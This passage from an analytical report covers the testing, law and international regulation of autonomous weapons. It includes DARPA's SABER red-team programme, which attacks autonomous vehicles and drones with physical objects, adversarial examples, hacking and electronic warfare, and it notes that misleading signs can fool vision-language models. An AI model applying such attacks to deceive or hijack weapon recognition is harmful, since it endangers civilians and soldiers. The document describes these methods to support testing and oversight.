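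Designers can reduce retesting by isolating critical code. If an update changes only the radio program, and that program can't affect target recognition, the old recognition trials remain valid. Testers can also run recorded scenes through the new software overnight. This catches old mistakes that have returned, but can miss new ones that the recordings don't trigger.

Security and testing therefore conflict. Fixing a hole quickly protects the weapon from hackers, but it also changes the software, which makes earlier test results less reliable.

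Simulation can supply many trials cheaply, but they are useful only if the simulated world resembles the real one in the ways that matter. In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, rejected only one test plan and one overall testing strategy, both because the programme had too few resources to check its simulations.

### Testing AI under attack

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) set out how to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions. Testers keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, so the developers can't tune the model to pass. The set includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs, and testers also evaluate performance under adversarial attack. The manual excluded generative AI because test procedures for it were not mature. That exclusion would probably cover the vision-language models that misleading signs can fool.

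Written procedures don't show that anyone can carry them out well. DARPA's *SABER* says that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", because researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulations or controlled laboratories. To find out more, the SABER programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

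Bastian (2025), the Army officer who manages the programme, sets out the plan in slides titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. Over 24 months, the team combines physical objects, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare. It spends nine months on a ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain, then nine on a drone that flies reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control. The main measure for the vehicle is its average speed, which the attackers try to reduce, and for the drone it is how often the mission fails.

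Bastian scores the red team with

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 5 kilometres an hour, P is 0.25. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled so that they can be added to P, and the θs are weights that sum to one. Quick, cheap and damaging attacks therefore give a high R. The team hopes to raise R by 40 per cent between the first and last of four experiments on each system. The slides describe 1/R as a proxy for security risk, which seems backwards, since 1/R is small when an attack is cheap and damaging.

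These measures suit a programme meant to produce better attackers and are less informative about wrongful engagements. A strike drone fails its mission if it returns without attacking or if it attacks a bus, but only the second failure kills people wrongfully.

SABER covers more than the recognition model. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that the attackers must consider effects on several sensors and will get different amounts of information about the systems. Comparing the results of attacks made with more and less information could show how much an enemy gains by capturing a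 copy of a system.

In February 2026 DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract with the arms company BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). No results appear to be public yet.

The testing office has published little about autonomy either. According to DOT&E, a report to Congress on testing whether AI systems survive attack is complete, but the office's annual summary doesn't give the findings. Its published recommendations are mostly requests for equipment and people. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for simulated ranges on which autonomous systems can run their real hardware and software, and says the Pentagon needs more experts in software integration and data analysis to quantify the risks of AI.

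### Fewer testers and faster fielding

After the May 2025 order to shrink the testing office, its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing congressional auditors. The cuts also removed senior civilians whose rank had helped the office deal with military leaders on more equal terms.

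GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff took on more programmes, some outside their expertise. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff also worried that the armed forces could use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, to avoid some tests. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand oversight of programmes on that route, but by February 2026 the office's list included 15 of them, Military Times reported.

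The Pentagon's stated aim was to remove functions that the law didn't require or that duplicated others. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote in DOT&E's annual report that threats and technology change too fast for the old pace of testing. He wants to combine the contractor's tests, the developers' tests and the final realistic tests, partly because faults are much cheaper to fix when testers find them early. GAO independently found in 2024 and 2025 that earlier reforms had struggled to speed up delivery, and delays leave people without the protection a weapon could provide.

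CNAS (2025), the research institute where Scharre works, argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash doesn't kill a pilot. Looser rules could speed up testing without reducing it, by allowing more trials in the same time. But someone independent still has to judge whether the trials were realistic, and the cuts left fewer people to do that.

It is too early to measure the effect on weapons. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, about the same share as over the previous nine years, but only four months of that year came after the order. In ten of its 28 system reports, the office could not fully assess how well a weapon worked or survived, because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data. If the Pentagon fields more weapons early, such gaps will probably become more common unless it also collects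 much more data on the weapons in use.

### A ship's missile defence and a drone in a town

An anti-ship missile has to fly at the ship to hit it, which limits what an enemy can disguise. The system can measure the missile's speed, height and direction. The Navy can also rehearse the attack using its unmanned test ship, firing targets at close range without risking sailors.

Live trials are expensive, though, and ten clean interceptions would show only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. The rest of the evidence has to come from simulation. A missile's flight is easier to simulate than human behaviour, but there are still gaps. DOT&E says the test ship is nearing the end of its life and the Navy's supersonic target needs to fly more realistic evasive manoeuvres. The intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes.

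Evidence that the system won't attack airliners is easier to collect. The Navy could run the system near a busy airport with its launchers disconnected and count how often it would have fired. If 300 airliners passed each day, the trials would cover 30,000 flights in 100 days, although repeated flights on one route wouldn't be fully independent. The trials would also include few cases like Iran Air Flight 655, which flew towards a warship during a battle and didn't answer its warnings.

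An army could fly an unarmed drone over a town in the same way and count how many harmless people its software flagged. But residents of a peaceful town don't run from shellfire or carry rifles to guard their livestock, and none of them is an enemy trying to look harmless. To test whether the software recognizes surrender, testers would need actors or combat video, and nobody may know what the people in the video meant to do. There seems to be no public equivalent of the Navy's test ship for an armed drone among civilians.

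| | Ship's missile defence | Anti-personnel drone in a town |
|---|---|---|
| What it must recognise | A fast object flying at the ship | A person's status, conduct and any surrender |
| Harmless examples for testing | Passing airliners | Pedestrians, mostly in peacetime |
| Hostile examples for testing | Target missiles | Actors; combat video with uncertain labels |
| What an enemy can vary | Speed, path, jamming, numbers | Clothes, objects, behaviour, surroundings |
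| Cost of holding fire | Possibly the ship | Usually a missed target |

The drone also needs a much lower error rate than a ship's automatic fire, because it makes so many more judgements. If it assessed each of the 990 harmless people in the earlier town 100 times in an hour, one error per 10,000 independent assessments would lead it to wrongly flag about ten people. Reducing the chance of flagging anyone to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 10 million, and demonstrating that rate would take some 30 million trials without an error. By comparison, if a ship's crew switched on automatic fire only during an attack, and 20 airliners came within range while it was on, an error rate of one in 10,000 per airliner would give about a 0.2 per cent chance of attacking one.

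The Navy could therefore build a reasonable statistical case for its system, at least against the missiles it knows about. An army that sent the drone would have to rely mainly on operating limits, such as a short flight and a single attack. These limits can be stricter than a ship's. If the drone holds fire whenever it is unsure, a fighter may escape, but the same rule on a ship may get the crew killed. And if the ship's interceptions were capped, an enemy could use them up by sending cheap drones ahead of the missiles.

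## What do the present rules require?

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, and neither does US policy. The law of war places duties on the people who buy, choose and launch weapons, whether or not the weapons are autonomous. Governments agreed on most of these duties in the 1970s, when hacking was not a serious concern, so they deal with mistakes about people much better than with hackers taking over weapons. In November 2026 governments agreed to draft rules specifically for autonomous weapons, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

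### Weapons reviews

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state doesn't have to publish the result, and no outside body checks it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

A lawyer can review a new bullet mostly by looking at the wounds it causes, but the legality of an autonomous weapon depends on how often its software makes mistakes and where the army plans to use it. A drone that confuses brooms with rifles might be lawful over open sea and unlawful in a town. A review based on poor tests of the weapon will therefore be unreliable.

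These reviews may not cover hacking. A review covers a weapon's normal, expected use, because people can misuse almost any weapon and the protocol's drafters did not expect states to foresee every misuse. An enemy's takeover of a drone looks more like misuse, so a reviewer could arguably approve a drone that is easy to hijack. Jamming, spoofing and decoys are harder to leave out, because an army should expect them in any serious war. A drone that attacks buses whenever someone interferes with its navigation has a fault in normal use. No court seems to have ruled on either point.

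Article 36 also doesn't specify when a software update turns an old weapon into a new one. An army that retrains its target detector every month could be relying on a legal review of software it no longer uses. French and American delegates told a Geneva meeting in September 2026 that governments still had to work out how to review modified systems, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

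### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of the protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the article doesn't oblige an army to rely on a radio link that jamming would cut.

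A commander who can't verify each target has to verify something broader, for example that only enemy trucks use a certain valley and that this will remain true until the drone's battery runs out. This is much easier if the drone flies for ten minutes than if it flies for three hours. A commander who knows of spoofing nearby can't rely on the drone's software to keep it within a set boundary.

The duty to cancel an attack is of little use when nobody can contact the weapon. The protocol doesn't settle whether launching such a weapon for a long search is itself a failure to take precautions. A strict reading would require a stop command wherever one could work, while a looser reading would require only that the commander's decision was reasonable at launch. Neither would require a person to approve every attack.

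### Who answers for a wrongful engagement

Suppose an autonomous drone kills people waiting at a bus stop. Legal responsibility depends on why it attacked.

If an enemy hijacks a drone and aims it at a bus stop, the hijackers, not the drone's owner, have carried out the attack and may be guilty of a war crime. The victims' families might complain that the owner had left a default password on the control station. The law of war requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians, but it sets no standard of computer security, so the complaint would be hard to win.

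Anyone on the enemy side who painted a marking on a bus to make the drone misclassify it would probably be guilty too, though there seems to be no precedent for using the other side's weapon in this way. The commander who launched the drone would be in legal trouble if testers had warned about such markings. If nobody could have known of the risk, the strike would probably count as an honest mistake.

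The hardest case for criminal law is when a drone misjudges without interference. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a person knows of a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who knows that the drones fail to recognise one surrender in 20 can expect them to attack some surrendering soldiers, but can't know which ones. It is unsettled whether such statistical knowledge is enough for guilt. A commander can also be punished for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but a drone can't commit a crime. The United States, Russia and China don't belong to the court, although they can prosecute their own soldiers.

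Responsibility is simpler for states. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a warring state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. It can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its soldiers chose to launch the drone. But few courts can compel a state to pay. Suing the manufacturer is often no easier. In 1988 the US Supreme Court shielded contractors from many lawsuits over design defects if they had followed the government's specifications.

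Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility can be meaningful only with meaningful human control. This seems too strong for states, which can owe compensation whether or not anyone approved the attack. It is more persuasive for criminal guilt, because a court can examine what an approver knew. But an approver may be blamed for an attack they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An approver who had 20 seconds to look at a false picture could become one.

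### The US directive

The Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but needn't control it manually. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgement for every weapon. A commander who chooses the target list, the area and the time could therefore satisfy the directive without seeing any targets.

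Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three officials again before troops receive them. The officials approve a type of weapon rather than individual attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming missiles and similar threats. The directive doesn't apply to mines.

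The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any such waiver, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

The directive has the most detailed rules on enemy interference of any document discussed here. Before a weapon reaches troops, officials must verify that it has protection against tampering and hacking, and that testers have considered what an enemy might do. Designers must make AI resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing". A weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area must stop or request input from its operator.

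Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, although a hijacker could try to use the same route.

The Pentagon's internal policy sets no numerical limit on errors. It requires the Pentagon to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving its military aims. It also has no specific rule on surrender or hostile intent. Operators must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, and officials must confirm that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive any of these requirements.

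### Washington in 2026

In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, the unpublished document contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would put the human on the loop instead of in it. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from a multi-year process and also strengthened the guidance on protecting civilians.

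On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS wants the update to cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even when that software isn't inside a weapon. This would make sense if officers approve a computer's suggestions in seconds, because the software is then choosing the target.

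The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December the January 2023 version still seems to be the latest one available to the public. The Pentagon could have missed the deadline or revised the text without publishing it. It has to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

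Congress may write some of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would make the existing review process law and require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how weapons selected their targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

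The Senate draft would require a human to supervise the weapon but not to approve each attack. Read strictly, it would rule out a drone with no radio, like those at Zaporizhzhia, because nobody could supervise or stop it. It would also require a channel for manual control, which an enemy could try to capture. The draft would give more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is much looser and would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive. Both were still committee drafts when Liang wrote in the summer, and he considered the Senate language's prospects uncertain.

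The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use more of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement doesn't mention safeguards, though the directive would still apply to the command.

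### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI models to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep its products out of military work, and Anthropic sued. Liang describes the Pentagon's treatment of the company in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a major American technology firm.

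Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in a public statement in late February. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. But he said today's AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

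Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement and had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal. It wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

Both sides said they didn't currently want to put Claude in charge of such weapons, so they disagreed mainly about who should decide. The Pentagon has a reasonable case that an elected government should set military policy, and that an army can't depend on software whose maker might object in the middle of a war. But US policy allows autonomous weapons after a senior review, so "any lawful use" would include them. Parnell's assurance described what the department wanted at the time, and a later secretary could want something else. Anthropic's refusal would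 only prevent its own models from being used in such weapons.

A contract clause is also a weak substitute for a rule about weapons. The dispute was about large general-purpose models, but a small attack drone typically uses a much smaller detector that an army can train itself or get elsewhere. The outcome of the dispute would not affect most of the drones now flying in Ukraine.

### The Geneva talks

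The international talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The convention has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block one.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One calls on states that develop or acquire these weapons to consider physical security and other safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. The principles aren't binding, and a government could comply with this one by considering the risks without acting on them.

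The expert group's report of September 2026 goes further on human judgement. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, listed a requirement for control and human judgement so that attacks comply with the law, measures to reduce risks during a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

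The report's wording doesn't seem to require human approval of each attack. According to a United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate said for the record, just before the report was adopted, that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". Her government also considers that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. Italy's delegate said afterwards that people can exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Under these interpretations, a commander who sets the area and target list before launch could satisfy the requirement.

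The chair's summary of the report mentions reducing risks in general but not hacking or spoofing. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), governments removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The design references matter for security because engineers have to build in encryption and protection against tampering before anyone uses the weapon. The 2019 principle therefore still seems to be the clearest international statement on hacking these weapons.

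Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The UN transcript supports the claim that some delegations weakened it. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human judgement and of ethical considerations.

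### The November conference

Before the members met on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. They can also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported.

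The choice of verb was deliberate. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that he said states would decide at the end whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible.

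Press accounts differ on who prevented a stronger result. Swiss radio and television reported that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, while CNA wrote that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. The decision was made by consensus, so there is no vote to check. The United Nations transcripts from September show only what governments wanted beforehand, but they suggest opposition was wider. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. Turkey said the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. The US delegate asked for a mandate of several years and more technical work, without openly rejecting a treaty.

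Most states support negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 member states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and by early September the figure was 70 of 128. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly decides by vote, so supporters could start talks there without the consent of Russia or the United States. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and neither country joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. A strict treaty without the main makers of autonomous weapons might still put pressure on them, but it would directly restrict few of the weapons in use.

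### What each side wants

The ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Its main reason is that users have difficulty predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons. The proposal would remove most of the judgements about intent that machines make badly. It would also rule out attacks on petrol stations, which are not military by nature. However, it would forbid an autonomous attack on uniformed soldiers in a trench with no civilians for miles, where distinction is fairly easy. Surrender could still be a problem there, which is a good reason to ban long searches but a weaker reason to ban every such attack.

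Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. "Meaningful" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate". A treaty would need to specify, for example, how long a weapon may search for targets and what its user must know about the area.

The US government argues that existing law applies and that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate. It wants experts to clarify how the law applies before anyone settles on new obligations, and suggests that governments voluntarily share their practices. In 2023 it issued a non-binding declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late November 2024. Russia agrees that existing law is enough and accepts the need for human control, but says each state should choose what form that control takes, which would let a government declare its own arrangements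 sufficient.

China told the September meeting that it supports the continuous development of rules, by consensus and within the convention. Its 2022 working paper distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which it described as lethal and indiscriminate, operating without human intervention from start to finish, impossible to stop once started, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon has to meet all of these criteria, a ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to build, because a working stop command would exempt a weapon.

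Ukraine still restricts fully autonomous targeting, according to a drone manufacturer who wants the restriction lifted, but it could change a national rule whenever the war required it. A treaty that required a radio link to every drone would harm Ukraine more than most countries because of the jamming at the front.

### Which rules cover hacking, and which cover intent?

| Rule or proposal | Status | Takeover and deception | Judging people |
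|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons reviews | Binding on the protocol's members | Partly, if interference is part of expected use | Yes, for weapons that attack people |
| Precautions in attack | Binding | Partly, when a commander knows of the danger | Yes |
| Protection of civilians and surrendering soldiers | Binding | No | Yes, directly |
| US directive | Internal US policy | Yes, in the most detail | Only through the law of war and rules of engagement |
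| Senate draft | Not law as of July | Partly, through supervision, records and tests | Through "human judgment", without a specific test |
| 2019 principle on security | Not binding | Yes, but states need only consider it | No |
| 2026 expert text | Not binding | Through general measures to reduce risk | Yes, through control and human judgement |
| ICRC's proposed ban | Proposal | No | Yes, by removing most such judgements |
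| Plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command | In preparation | No | No |

Armies have a reason to protect their own weapons from hijackers, which may be why governments have felt less need for a treaty about it. Enemy soldiers who want to surrender can't influence the software in the drone above them, so they depend much more on outside rules. But an army may still not bother to secure its cheap drones, and if someone hijacks one, the victims may be civilians who had no part in that decision.

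A treaty on security would also be hard to enforce. To prove that its weapons are hard to hack, a government might have to show inspectors the code, which would help anyone who wanted to attack the weapons. Turkey has said that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training data. A duty to keep a human approver is hard to verify too, because a software change can remove the approver without visibly changing the drone. A limit on flight time or the number of warheads is easier to check, because an inspector can examine the battery or count the warheads without reading any code.
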